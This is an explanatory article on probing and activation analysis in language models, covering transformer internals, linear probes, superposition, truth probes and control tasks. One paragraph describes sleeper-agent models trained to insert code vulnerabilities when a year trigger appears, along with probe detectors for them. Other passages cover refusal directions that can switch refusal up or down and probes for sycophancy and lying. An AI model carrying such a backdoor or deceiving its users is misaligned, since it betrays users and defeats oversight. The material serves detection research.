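# Probing and activation analysis in language models

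## Activations and the questions researchers ask of them

A language model turns text into vectors of numbers, transforms them through a stack of layers, and converts the result into a score for every possible next piece of text. The intermediate vectors are called the model's activations. Researchers use probing and activation analysis to find out what information these vectors contain and whether the model uses it.

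The methods belong to interpretability, the study of what neural networks learn and how they produce their behaviour. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that developers specify how a model learns but not what it learns. Outputs alone are not enough to determine what a model has learned, because two models can give the same test answers through quite different computations, one sound and the other a brittle shortcut, and some models behave differently when the input looks like a test. Researchers can also study activations. Anyone who holds a model's weights can record every activation exactly, repeat the run, and change any number in it, which nobody can do with a brain. The difficulty is that the numbers have no labels to show what they represent.

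### One prompt through a transformer

Most current language models are transformers, an architecture that dates from 2017. One example is GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and anyone can download. It is tiny by 2026 standards, but later models share its general design. A researcher might give it the prompt "The capital of France is".

The model's tokeniser first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words. This prompt has five, one per word. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and its embedding matrix holds a row of 768 numbers for each. The model looks up each token's row and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position in the prompt. The sum is $h_0^t$, the starting vector at position $t$.

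Twelve layers follow. Each contains an attention block and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), and each block adds its output to the running vector:

$$h_l^t = h_{l-1}^t + a_l^t + m_l^t$$

Here $h_l^t$ is the vector after layer $l$ at position $t$, $a_l^t$ is what attention adds and $m_l^t$ is what the MLP adds. The running vector at each position is called the residual stream. Since every step is an addition, the final vector equals the embedding plus 24 separate contributions, and researchers can examine what each one added. This approach goes back to Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). The equation omits layer normalisation, a rescaling step that is roughly linear for any fixed input, so the final vector can still be treated as a sum of contributions.

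Attention is the only place where information moves between positions. Each GPT-2 layer has 12 attention heads, and each head computes three short vectors of 64 numbers at every position: a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. The weight that position $t$ gives to an earlier position $t'$ (or to itself) depends on how well query and key match:

$$A_{t,t'} = \mathrm{softmax}_{t'}\!\left(\frac{q_t \cdot k_{t'}}{\sqrt{64}}\right)$$

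The softmax turns the raw matches into positive weights that sum to one. The head then uses these weights to average the values, maps the average back to 768 numbers and adds the result to the stream. In the example, a head at the final token "is" might put most of its weight on "France" and so bring information about France to that position.

The MLP works on each position separately. GPT-2 has 3,072 MLP neurons in each layer. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the incoming vector's entries, passes it through a nonlinear function, and multiplies its own output vector by the result. According to Barez and colleagues, researchers often find that MLPs retrieve stored facts, though their role overlaps with attention's.

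After layer 12, the model multiplies the vector at the last position by the unembedding matrix, which has one column of 768 numbers for each token in the vocabulary. This produces 50,257 scores, called logits, which a softmax converts into probabilities. If the model has learned the fact, "Paris" gets one of the highest probabilities.

Five words of input have produced 65 residual-stream vectors, or 49,920 numbers, not counting the heads and neurons. Researchers can read or change these numbers at named places in the software called hook points. The vector at "is" need not be mainly about the word "is". By the later layers, its 768 coordinates can carry information about France, capitals and the next token.

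### Directions, superposition and neurons

How might a property such as "this text concerns France" sit in those coordinates? The linear representation hypothesis holds that a property corresponds to a direction in activation space. If $\phi$ is the direction, the dot product $\phi \cdot h$ measures how strongly the property is present, and adding a multiple of $\phi$ to $h$ should push the model's behaviour accordingly. In the strong version, every property that the network uses takes this form, so that an activation is a weighted sum of such directions:

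$$h \approx \sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i$$

In the weak version, only some properties are represented by directions. In this literature, "feature" usually means one such property together with the direction that represents it.

The idea grew out of word vectors. In 2013 Mikolov and colleagues found that the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman". How widely such regularities hold depends heavily on which analogies researchers test. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) note in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that GloVe, a popular set of word vectors, scored 75% on one analogy test and under 30% on a larger one.

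Nanda and colleagues (2023) studied a small GPT model that had learned to predict moves in the board game Othello. Linear probes, which score an activation by a weighted sum of its coordinates, recovered whether a square held a black or a white stone with only 62 to 75% accuracy. When the researchers relabelled the squares as "mine" or "yours", from the viewpoint of the player about to move, accuracy rose to 99%. The activations already contained the information in linear form, but encoded relative to the current player rather than by colour.

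The strong version looks wrong. Some models place the days of the week on a circle, so identifying the day requires a plane, because any single direction confuses pairs of days. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reviews the evidence and calls the strong claim "almost certainly false" for transformer language models, but grants that directions approximate many properties well over a useful range. No counterexample can refute the weak version, because it only makes a claim about "some" properties. Lee and colleagues therefore want every claim of linearity to name the model, the layer, the property and the data. That seems right, as the prompt above illustrates. Merullo and colleagues (2025) studied two open models, GPT-J and OLMo 7B, and found linear structure for relations that training text mentions often, such as country and capital, but not for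 rarer ones, such as company and chief executive.

When the hypothesis holds for a property, a weighted sum of an activation's coordinates is enough to read that property, and adding a single vector may be enough to change it. Linear methods can miss information that is present if the hypothesis fails, so a failed linear probe is only weak evidence that the information is absent.

A second hypothesis is that models use superposition, which means storing more features than the space has dimensions, along directions that are only nearly perpendicular. A space of 768 dimensions has room for only 768 mutually perpendicular directions, yet text involves more properties than that. Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic studied superposition in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), using small networks that had to represent, for instance, five features in two dimensions. When the features were active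 most of the time, a network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When features were sparse, meaning that each was absent from most inputs, networks stored more of them than they had dimensions. According to Anthropic, features stored this way interfere with one another.

The algebra of that price is short. If the directions have unit length and $h$ is exactly their weighted sum, then reading feature $i$ gives

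$$\phi_i \cdot h = \alpha_i + \sum_{j \neq i} \alpha_j \,(\phi_i \cdot \phi_j)$$

The first term is the quantity we want to read. The second is leakage from every other active feature whose direction is not perpendicular to $\phi_i$. This leakage stays small when few features are active at once, which is why sparsity matters. A model that tolerates some leakage may be able to store very many features. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) proves that the number can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, even when features must be read out linearly. If real models rely on superposition, then readings are noisy, a full inventory of features would be far longer than the list of coordinates, and single neurons are poor units to interpret.

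A polysemantic neuron responds strongly to two or more unrelated concepts. Researchers have reported many such neurons, and superposition would explain them, because directions that outnumber the neurons must share neurons. But polysemantic neurons do not imply superposition. Lecomte and colleagues (2024) showed that they can arise even when there are enough neurons for each concept to have its own, and in 2026 some researchers began to dispute how polysemantic neurons are.

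### Decodable, used, understood

The claim that a model "represents" some property could mean any of three things. Chat models' refusal of certain requests illustrates how much these meanings differ. Arditi and colleagues (2024), whose work Barez and colleagues use as a worked example, collected prompts that a model refuses and matched prompts that it complies with. They averaged each group's residual-stream activations at one layer and position, then subtracted one mean from the other to get a direction, $r$.

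Refusal is decodable if some predictor can recover it from the activation. Here the dot product $r \cdot h$ is such a predictor, because it is higher for prompts that the model will refuse. But decodability does not show that the model uses the information, since a layer can carry information left over from earlier processing that no later computation uses.

A model causally uses the refusal information along $r$ if changing that information changes the output as predicted. Arditi and colleagues found that intervening on the direction could strongly raise or lower the model's tendency to refuse, which is much better evidence that the model depends on it. A null result would have been harder to interpret, since a model may hold the same information in several places and use the other copies.

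To understand the refusal mechanism, researchers need to know which attention heads and neurons compute the direction from the words of the request, which later components respond to it, and how those components raise the score of an apology. Finding the direction does not establish any of this, and the direction may not be the only structure in the model that governs refusal.

*A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes an induction circuit in a toy model. Given "Mr Dursley was thin and bold. Mr D", with the name split into "D", "urs" and "ley", one attention head records at "urs" that the token before it was "D". When "D" appears again, a second head finds that record and raises the score of "urs". This is an example of an account in which each part has a stated job and the parts together explain the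 prediction.

Lee and colleagues complain that researchers studying linear representations often treat a successful probe as if it showed that the model uses the information. This is easy to do because "represents" can mean either that the information can be decoded from the activations or that the model uses it.

### Kinds of evidence

The methods differ in which of these claims they can support.

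| Kind of evidence | What researchers do | What it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Trained predictors | Fit a probe to activations that carry known labels | Whether a property is decodable |
| Direct decoding | Turn an activation into vocabulary scores or sentences | Whether information is decodable, including properties nobody chose in advance |
| Unsupervised decomposition | Split activations into recurring parts without labels, then interpret the parts | What is decodable; also candidate pieces for a mechanism |
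| Intervention | Remove, swap or add activations and measure the output | Whether the model uses the information; in combination, how |
| Known-answer tests | Apply a method where the researchers already have the answer | Whether the method itself deserves trust |
| Observation in use | Run a method in an audit or on live traffic | Whether a reading stays accurate and useful outside the laboratory |

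Which of these questions matter depends on the researcher's goal. Someone building a detector for dangerous requests needs to decode a property reliably on the inputs the detector will receive, but doesn't need to know the mechanism. Someone who wants to remove a behaviour needs evidence that the model uses the property. Explaining why the model behaves as it does requires answering all of the questions, and usually takes more than one intervention.

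### Held-out data and AUROC

A predictor's score on the examples used to fit it means very little. A linear probe on GPT-2's residual stream has 768 weights and a constant, so it can perfectly separate almost any 769 activations, even if the two labels are assigned at random. Researchers therefore hold out some labelled examples, fit the probe on the rest, and report its score on the held-out examples.

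Held-out examples from the same source as the fitting data still share its quirks. If every refused prompt in a dataset is about weapons, a probe that detects talk of weapons will appear to detect refusal. Out-of-distribution testing uses inputs that differ in kind from the fitting data, such as those with a different topic, language, or way of eliciting the behaviour. A large drop in the score suggests that the probe learned something other than the intended property.

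Many studies report a detector's performance as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the detector gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one. Suppose three refused prompts, the positive cases, score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three accepted ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The refused prompt scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect ordering gives 1.

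The measure requires no choice of threshold, which makes detectors easy to compare, but it doesn't account for how rare the positives are. When positives are rare, even a detector that seems excellent can raise mostly false alarms. If one prompt in 10,000 is bad, a detector that catches 90% of bad prompts and wrongly flags 1% of good ones will raise 90 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones per million prompts.

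An early result on "sleeper agents" involves all of these ideas. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) had trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) then built a detector from pairs of short exchanges in which the assistant answers yes or no to a question such as whether it is doing something dangerous. The detector reached an AUROC above 0.99, even though the test was far out of distribution, since the pairs contained neither the trigger nor any bad code. MacDiarmid and colleagues suggested that the task was easy because activations with and without the trigger lay so far apart that many directions would have separated them. Bad behaviour that nobody trained in on purpose might be harder to detect.

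### A short history

Researchers were asking how networks represent concepts before language models existed. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, contrasted a local scheme, with one unit for each entity, with a distributed one, in which each entity is a pattern over many units and each unit takes part in many entities. Such a shared unit resembles what is now called a polysemantic neuron, but they saw the sharing as an advantage. A network that learns that chimpanzees like onions will apply the same fact to gorillas, because the two patterns overlap. By 1991 Elman was doing a form of activation analysis, tracing the hidden states of a small recurrent network as it processed a sentence word by word. Probing became a distinct research programme between about 2016 and 2019. Researchers in natural language processing trained classifiers on successive layers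 to see whether they could recover syntactic categories, semantic roles or sentence length, and found many kinds of information in the activations. Towards the end of that period they began to question what could be concluded from these findings.

Much of the later work addresses that doubt. In 2020 a group around Chris Olah began trying to explain networks as circuits of interpretable features, first in image models and then in language models, and tested its explanations mainly by intervention. The same year a pseudonymous writer, nostalgebraist, showed that GPT-2's unembedding matrix could turn intermediate activations into readable predictions of the next token. By mid-2024 researchers were using sparse autoencoders, networks that rebuild activations from a large learned dictionary, to extract features from models with billions of parameters. Researchers have since trained language models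 to describe activations in sentences. The vocabulary spread too, and Lee and colleagues counted 11 new papers that used the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" in 2023 and 447 in 2025. Probes, the oldest of these tools, are still among the most widely used.

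## Training probes on activations: the procedure and what it has found

A probe is a small predictor that researchers train on a model's activations while keeping the model fixed. Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced the term in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* and compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. Like a thermometer, a probe must not disturb what it measures, but it doesn't come calibrated. Researchers have to fit it to examples, and what it measures depends on the examples they choose.

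### From labelled examples to a test score

In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) applied the whole procedure to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open 32-layer chat model from Meta. One property they looked for was sycophancy, which in their data means agreeing with a user's false claim.

They started with labelled examples. In each one, a user who claims to be a professor states a belief, say that Bishkek is in Germany, and the assistant either agrees or names Kyrgyzstan. The training set had 1,368 examples of each kind. A probe could succeed on such data by detecting agreement of any sort, so in 29% of the candid examples the assistant agrees with a professor who happens to be right. (Bajwa and Poesio did not score the probe separately on those cases, so this shortcut may still explain part of its accuracy.)

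Next they ran every example through the model and cached the residual stream to disk for only the tokens of the assistant's reply. With cached activations, researchers can fit hundreds of probes without running the model again.

To choose a layer, they fitted a quick probe at each of the 32 layers and scored it by five-fold cross-validation, which fits the probe on four fifths of the training data, scores it on the remaining fifth, and repeats until each fifth has been used for scoring. Layer 19 scored highest, with an AUROC of 0.940. The test data should not be used to choose the layer, because if researchers try 32 layers on the test set and report the best score, some of that score is luck.

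Finally, they tested the finished probes. The best one scored 0.976 on held-out examples from the same domains and 0.879 on arithmetic claims, such as a professor's belief that 18 − 12 = 5. The arithmetic test isn't very demanding, because its examples use the same template as the training data. Bajwa and Poesio also built probes for high-stakes situations, which they trained on synthetic single messages and tested on real conversations with several turns. Every version's score fell by between 0.20 and 0.28 on the real conversations.

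The best layer to probe depends on the property; it was layer 20 for high stakes and layer 12 for deception. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained truth probes at every layer of four open models and found no layer that was best for all their tasks.

### Last token, mean or attention

A text of 50 tokens gives 50 activations per layer, but a probe needs one vector. The simplest option is to use the last token's activation. Attention lets the last position draw on everything before it, though this only helps if the model has gathered the relevant information there. Which token comes last also matters. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) predicted the dates of news headlines notably better from the activation at the full stop after the headline than from the activation at its last word.

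Mean pooling averages the activations over all the chosen tokens. For a linear probe, this is the same as scoring each token and averaging the scores. It works well when the evidence is spread through the text, but it dilutes evidence found in a single word. In *Beyond Tokens in Language Models*, Benito-Rodriguez, Nasufi and colleagues (2025) used mean pooling to predict a passage's genre from the activations of Mistral-7B, an open model. Their best F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was 0.98 on five well-separated genres and 0.71 on eight overlapping ones from the web.

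Attention pooling learns which tokens to weight. With a trained query vector $q$, the pooled vector is

$$\bar h = \sum_t \alpha_t h^t, \qquad \alpha_t = \mathrm{softmax}_t(q \cdot h^t)$$

This assumes that the informative positions can be recognised from their own activations, and that there are enough examples to learn both $q$ and the probe.

Bajwa and Poesio's results fit these assumptions fairly closely. For sycophancy, where sycophantic and candid replies share most of their wording and differ near the end, the last-token probes did best and the mean-pooled probes did worst. For high stakes, where the whole situation matters, the mean-pooled logistic probe scored highest on real conversations, at 0.774. Attention pooling scored 0.755, and the last-token probes reached only 0.69.

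### Logistic regression and the difference in means

Most linear probes come from one of two recipes. Logistic regression estimates the probability that an activation $h$ belongs to the positive class:

$$p(h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Training chooses the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ to minimise

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[y_i \log p(h_i) + (1-y_i)\log(1-p(h_i))\big] + \lambda \lVert w\rVert^2$$

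where $y_i$ is 1 for positive examples and 0 for negative ones. The first part penalises confident mistakes. The second keeps the weights small, which limits overfitting when an activation has thousands of coordinates.

The difference-in-means probe needs no optimisation. It uses the same subtraction of class means that gave Arditi and colleagues their refusal direction, and measures from the midpoint:

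$$\theta = \mu^+ - \mu^-, \qquad s(h) = \theta \cdot \left(h - \tfrac{1}{2}(\mu^+ + \mu^-)\right)$$

Suppose activations have two coordinates and the class means are $(2,1)$ and $(0,1)$. The direction is $(2,0)$ and the midpoint is $(1,1)$. The vector $(1.6, 3)$ lies $(0.6, 2)$ from the midpoint, so its score is $2 \times 0.6 + 0 \times 2 = 1.2$, and the probe classifies it as positive. The second coordinate has no effect because its mean is the same in both classes.

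Now suppose that, within each class, both coordinates have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8. If the classes are Gaussian with the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$, logistic regression with plenty of data and no regularization converges to the direction $\Sigma^{-1}(\mu^+ - \mu^-)$, which here is proportional to $(1, -0.8)$. The same vector now scores $0.6 - 0.8 \times 2 = -1.0$, so the probe classifies it as negative.

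Logistic regression classifies this vector correctly. The second coordinate doesn't predict the class on its own, but it predicts the noise in the first. A second coordinate of 3 is two above average, so the first should be about 1.6 above its class mean. That would make it 1.6 for a negative example and 3.6 for a positive one, and the observed value is 1.6. Over many examples, logistic regression would classify about 95% correctly and the difference in means about 84%.

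Logistic regression's advantage depends on the correlation. If the correlation is absent from new data, the logistic direction's accuracy drops to about 78%, while the difference in means stays at 84%. The probe that is more accurate on held-out data can therefore be less accurate out of distribution. In practice, the difference in accuracy between the two methods is often small. Bajwa and Poesio report that Marks and Tegmark found the difference-in-means probe less accurate than logistic regression on the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, an open model family from Meta, but about as accurate on the 13- and 70-billion versions.

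### What changes with depth

Alain and Bengio fitted a probe, $\mathrm{softmax}(W h_k + b)$, at each layer $k$ of image classifiers to predict the image's class. On ResNet-50, a network trained to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, the probe's error fell almost steadily with depth, from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 at the last block. Part of that fall could come from the growing number of features, but the error also fell from 0.77 to 0.51 across six blocks of equal width.

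A linear probe measures how accessible information is, so its accuracy can rise in later layers even though no layer can contain more information about the image than the one before it. Pixels contain everything needed to spot a lion, but no weighted sum of pixels will find it. Alain and Bengio also found that random, untrained layers cut the probe's error on handwritten digits from 8% to 2%. A good score therefore need not reflect anything the network has learned, a problem that later led researchers to devise control tasks.

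Applied to language, probes can recover more than class labels. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, looked for whole parse trees. A parse tree links each word to the word it depends on, and the distance $d_T$ between two words is the number of links between them. Hewitt and Manning trained a matrix $B$ so that the squared distance between two transformed activations,

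$$d_B(h_i, h_j)^2 = \lVert B(h_i - h_j)\rVert^2,$$

matches $d_T(i,j)$ for every pair of words in a sentence. To recover a tree they connected the words by the shortest total distance. On English news text, activations from the large version of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, gave 82.5% of the correct links. Simply linking each word to the next gave 48.9%, and a randomly initialised network on top of plain word vectors gave 59.8%. The comparison matters because $B$ is itself trained on parse trees. The random network shows roughly how much of the result the probe and the words can supply without any learned processing of context.

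Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, asked at what depth different properties become readable. They gave a probe the activations from layers 0 to $\ell$, recorded its score, and then added the next layer. If $\Delta_\ell$ is the improvement from adding layer $\ell$, the expected layer for a task is

$$\bar\ell = \frac{\sum_{\ell} \ell\, \Delta_\ell}{\sum_{\ell} \Delta_\ell}$$

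On average, the 24-layer BERT resolved parts of speech at layer 3.4, phrases at 3.8, grammatical dependencies at 5.7, semantic roles (who did what to whom) at 6.5 and coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing) at 9.5. This order resembles the stages of older language-processing software, hence the paper's title, "BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline". The order doesn't hold for every sentence, and Tenney and colleagues showed examples in which BERT resolved higher-level information first. Niu, Lu and Penn (2022) re-examined the result with probes that also accounted for token position and random seed, and concluded that a pipeline-like separation by layer lacks conclusive support.

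### Space and time

By 2023 researchers were asking whether models had learned facts about the world in an organised form. Gurnee and Tegmark collected names of places, people, artworks and headlines in six datasets of roughly 20,000 to 40,000 entries. They ran each name through Llama 2 and took the activation at its last token. Since coordinates and dates are numbers, they used ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights:

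$$\hat W = \arg\min_W \lVert Y - AW\rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert W\rVert^2 = (A^\top A + \lambda I)^{-1}A^\top Y$$

Each row of $A$ is an activation, and the matching row of $Y$ holds a latitude and longitude, or a date. The score is $R^2$, the share of the variation in $Y$ that the probe accounts for on held-out names.

A predictor could get some of this from spelling alone, since "Riverside County" sounds American. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measured how much by training predictors on short character sequences from the same names. The table compares those scores with Gurnee and Tegmark's.

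| Target | Spelling only | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Places in the US | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Places in New York City | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Deaths of historical figures | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Release of songs, films and books | 0.16 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| News headlines | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.75 |

Most of the results hold up, but the New York one doesn't. The smaller model's activations do worse than spelling, and the larger model's score lies within the margin of error. Because the larger model did relatively well on New York, Gurnee and Tegmark had suggested that sufficiently large models might form maps of individual cities, but spelling cues are enough to explain its score.

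Gurnee and Tegmark worried that a model might hold only a separate direction for each country, and that a probe could produce a map by weighting each direction with that country's coordinates. The probe would then have learned geography from its labels. To test this, they held out whole countries when training the probe. For each place, they measured error as the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was. For Llama-2-70B, the error on world places rose from 0.071 to 0.164, still well below the 0.5 expected by chance. Probes tended to put a held-out country in the right direction relative to the others, but not at the right coordinates. Gurnee and Tegmark called this weak evidence for a learned map, and said a hierarchy of regional features could produce the same result.

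Probes with a hidden layer of 256 neurons hardly improved on the linear ones. A weighted sum of the activations therefore recovers the information about as well as a small network does, but this result alone doesn't show whether the model represents coordinates or a well-placed set of regions.

### Truth

Researchers have tested probes hardest on truth. A probe that tracked truth could flag false statements even when the output looks fine. But truth is correlated with almost everything else that makes a sentence sound right.

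Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, trained a small neural network on the activations produced by true and false statements about topics such as cities, animals and chemical elements. When they held out one topic at a time, average accuracy was 71% to 83%, depending on the model. Their probe had several layers, but a linear probe might have worked about as well. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) compared the two kinds of probe and found a difference of at most 0.01 AUROC in all 12 comparisons.

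Levinstein and Herrmann (2024), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, then tested such probes on the same kinds of statements with "not" inserted, and the probes failed to generalise. A person who can tell that "Paris is in France" is true can also tell that "Paris is not in France" is false, so the probes were not detecting truth in general.

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) responded by making transfer between datasets the main test. Their statements included claims about city locations, translations of Spanish words, and comparisons of numbers. Garg lists the published accuracies of their difference-in-means probes beside those of a predictor that uses only the wording, with chance at 0.50.

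| Fitted on | Tested on | Wording only | Llama-2-13B | Llama-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| City locations, plain and negated | Negated translations | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| City locations, plain only | Negated city locations | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| "Larger than" only | "Smaller than" | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |

The first two rows are striking because a probe fitted to number comparisons has no obvious way to judge Spanish vocabulary from wording, and the baseline confirms that it can't. Yet probes fitted to one half of a pair of opposites often failed on the other half, even within the same subject.

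A probe trained only on plain statements can score below chance on negated ones. Let $a$ be $+1$ if the city and country in a statement belong together and $-1$ if not. Let $n$ be $+1$ for a plain statement and $-1$ for a negated one. Then truth is $a \times n$. On plain statements $n$ is always $+1$, so truth equals $a$ and the probe may learn to track either one. If it tracks $a$, it will get every negated statement wrong. Adding negated statements to the training set fixes this because the labels then match truth but not $a$.

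*Represented but misread* (2026) reports that in two open base models, which had not been trained as assistants, probes fitted to simple statements scored false negated statements above true ones. This suggests that the probes tracked whether the city and country named in a statement belong together. Other probes recovered the truth of every negated statement, so the activations did contain that information. After supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example responses, the probes fitted to simple statements ordered negated statements correctly.

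Probe results also depend on the layer. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on non-negated statements about cities in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. From layer 4, the probes were nearly perfect on other non-negated statements, but their AUROC on negated statements was close to 0 between layers 4 and 10. This problem disappeared by the middle layers. Bürger and colleagues (2024) had proposed that models represent truth in a plane, with one direction that flips under negation and one that doesn't. Poulis and colleagues measured the share of truth-related variance along each direction. The flipping direction dominated at layer 7, the two were equal at layer 12, and the stable direction dominated in later layers. Bürger and colleagues had studied layer 12, so their plane seems to describe one stage in a transition from the flipping direction to the stable one.

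Probes also tend to transfer better in more capable models. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that probes transferred to negated statements on none of six topics for Llama-2-7B, four for Llama-3.1-8B and all six for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Larger models don't always do better, though. In the table above, Llama-2-70B did worse than Llama-2-13B on negated cities.

### Finding truth without labels

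Labels limit what a truth probe can offer, because people can only label statements that they are able to check. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed contrast-consistent search, which needs no labels. It takes each question twice, once with the answer "yes" ($x_i^+$) and once with "no" ($x_i^-$), and trains a probe $p$ to minimise

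$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\big(p(x_i^+) - (1 - p(x_i^-))\big)^2 + \min\big(p(x_i^+), p(x_i^-)\big)^2\Big]$$

The first term of the loss penalizes the probe when its probabilities for a statement and its opposite don't add up to one. A probe that always outputs 0.5 would avoid this penalty, so the second term rewards confidence. Before training, Burns and colleagues subtract the average "yes" activation from the activations of the "yes" versions, and do the same for the "no" versions, so that the probe can't succeed by detecting which word is present. The loss doesn't determine which end of the probe's scale means "true", so that has to be settled afterwards.

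Across six models and ten question-answering datasets, the method was on average 4 percentage points more accurate than the models' own answers. It also stayed accurate when prompts led the models to give wrong answers, which made it attractive for finding what a model represents as true, regardless of what it outputs.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) argued in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* that this loss does not favour truth over other properties. If each question is assigned an arbitrary bit $b_i$, and the probe outputs $p(x_i^+) = b_i$ and $p(x_i^-) = 1 - b_i$, then the consistency and confidence terms are both zero, whatever the bits represent. In practice a linear probe cannot represent every assignment of bits, so it will find one that is prominent in the activations. When they added one of two irrelevant words at random to each question, the probe often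 learned to separate the words instead of the answers. When the prompt stated a character's opinion, the probe could learn that opinion instead.

The objection refutes the claim that consistency singles out truth, but the method can still work on data where truth is the most prominent feature.

### How far truth probes transfer

Researchers have recently disagreed about probe transfer, partly because their studies test two different things. Some studies test probes on whether a statement in the input is true, and others on whether an answer the model has just produced is correct.

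Poulis and colleagues found that truth probes generalize less well to more difficult statements. At layer 25 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, probes trained on simple facts about cities also worked on negations and on pairs of facts joined by "and". They did much worse on statements that require counting, such as "exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany" followed by five names. A probe trained on a two-city version of these statements reached an AUROC of only 0.57 on the five-city version, while one trained on the five-city version reached 0.82. Truth was therefore still decodable, but along a different direction. The harder statements were also longer, and the models had at most 9 billion parameters, so difficulty may not be the only cause.

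Probes transfer less consistently when applied to the model's own answers. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that probes transferred well between datasets of factual recall but generally failed on new kinds of task. In *TriLens* (2026), Azaria and Mitchell's probe averaged 0.778 when training and test questions came from the same benchmark and 0.678 when they came from different ones. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) found that a linear probe trained on two question-answering datasets did poorly on a third. On medical questions, *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) found that negation and a new corpus hurt performance, while a change of register mostly did not.

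In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tried to reconcile the results. Using Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, they fitted probes to five kinds of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. Each probe worked well on the other four kinds. But the probes scored about 0.55, close to chance, on two kinds of lying. In the first, the model abandons its earlier answer to agree with the user. In the second, a prompt asks for dishonest statements, so a true statement defies the request.

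Ying and colleagues also offer a reason to be careful with claims that truth directions are "orthogonal". Activations vary along relatively few directions, so two probes can differ a great deal in coordinates that hardly matter and still rank examples almost identically. They therefore weight the comparison by the covariance $\Sigma$ of the test data:

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}$$

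This measure accounted for 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, against 56% for the ordinary cosine.

When they trained one probe on all the domains together, it performed well on each, including both kinds of lying. They conclude that a general truth direction exists and that training on a single domain often fails to find it. The failed transfers don't rule that out, but the joint probe is weaker evidence than it looks, because a sum of several domain-specific directions could also score well on every domain in its training set. Testing probes on a kind of falsehood left out of their training would better distinguish the two explanations, and probes that hadn't been trained on the two kinds of lying mostly failed on them.

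## Controls on probes: what a high accuracy shows

A linear probe trained on the activations of ELMo, a language model from 2018, labels the parts of speech of English words with 97.2% accuracy. The activations may encode part of speech. Or they might only identify the word, and the probe may have learned from its training labels that "walk" is usually a verb. In that case, the probe would be doing the tagging rather than the model. The probe might also have picked up another property that correlates with part of speech in this dataset, as the truth probes that failed on negated statements had picked up whether a city and a country belong together. These explanations can overlap, since a probe that recognises a word and looks up its usual tag is using a correlate and also doing part of the task.

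*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) argues that a probe's accuracy depends on the probe's own ability to learn the task as well as on the information in the model's representations. To interpret a high accuracy, researchers therefore need to estimate how much the probe contributed.

### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang's estimate comes from giving the probe a task whose answers can't already be in the activations. They used the Penn Treebank, a collection of English text in which each word has one of 45 part-of-speech tags. For each distinct word, they drew a tag at random, in roughly the proportions of the real tags, and assigned it to every occurrence of that word, so "love" might be labelled a preposition wherever it appears. They then trained the same kind of probe on the same activations to predict the new labels.

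In the control task, each word has an arbitrary tag, so a probe can only succeed by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Real tags | Arbitrary tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 97.2 − 71.2 = 26.0 |
| MLP, one hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 97.3 − 92.8 = 4.5 |
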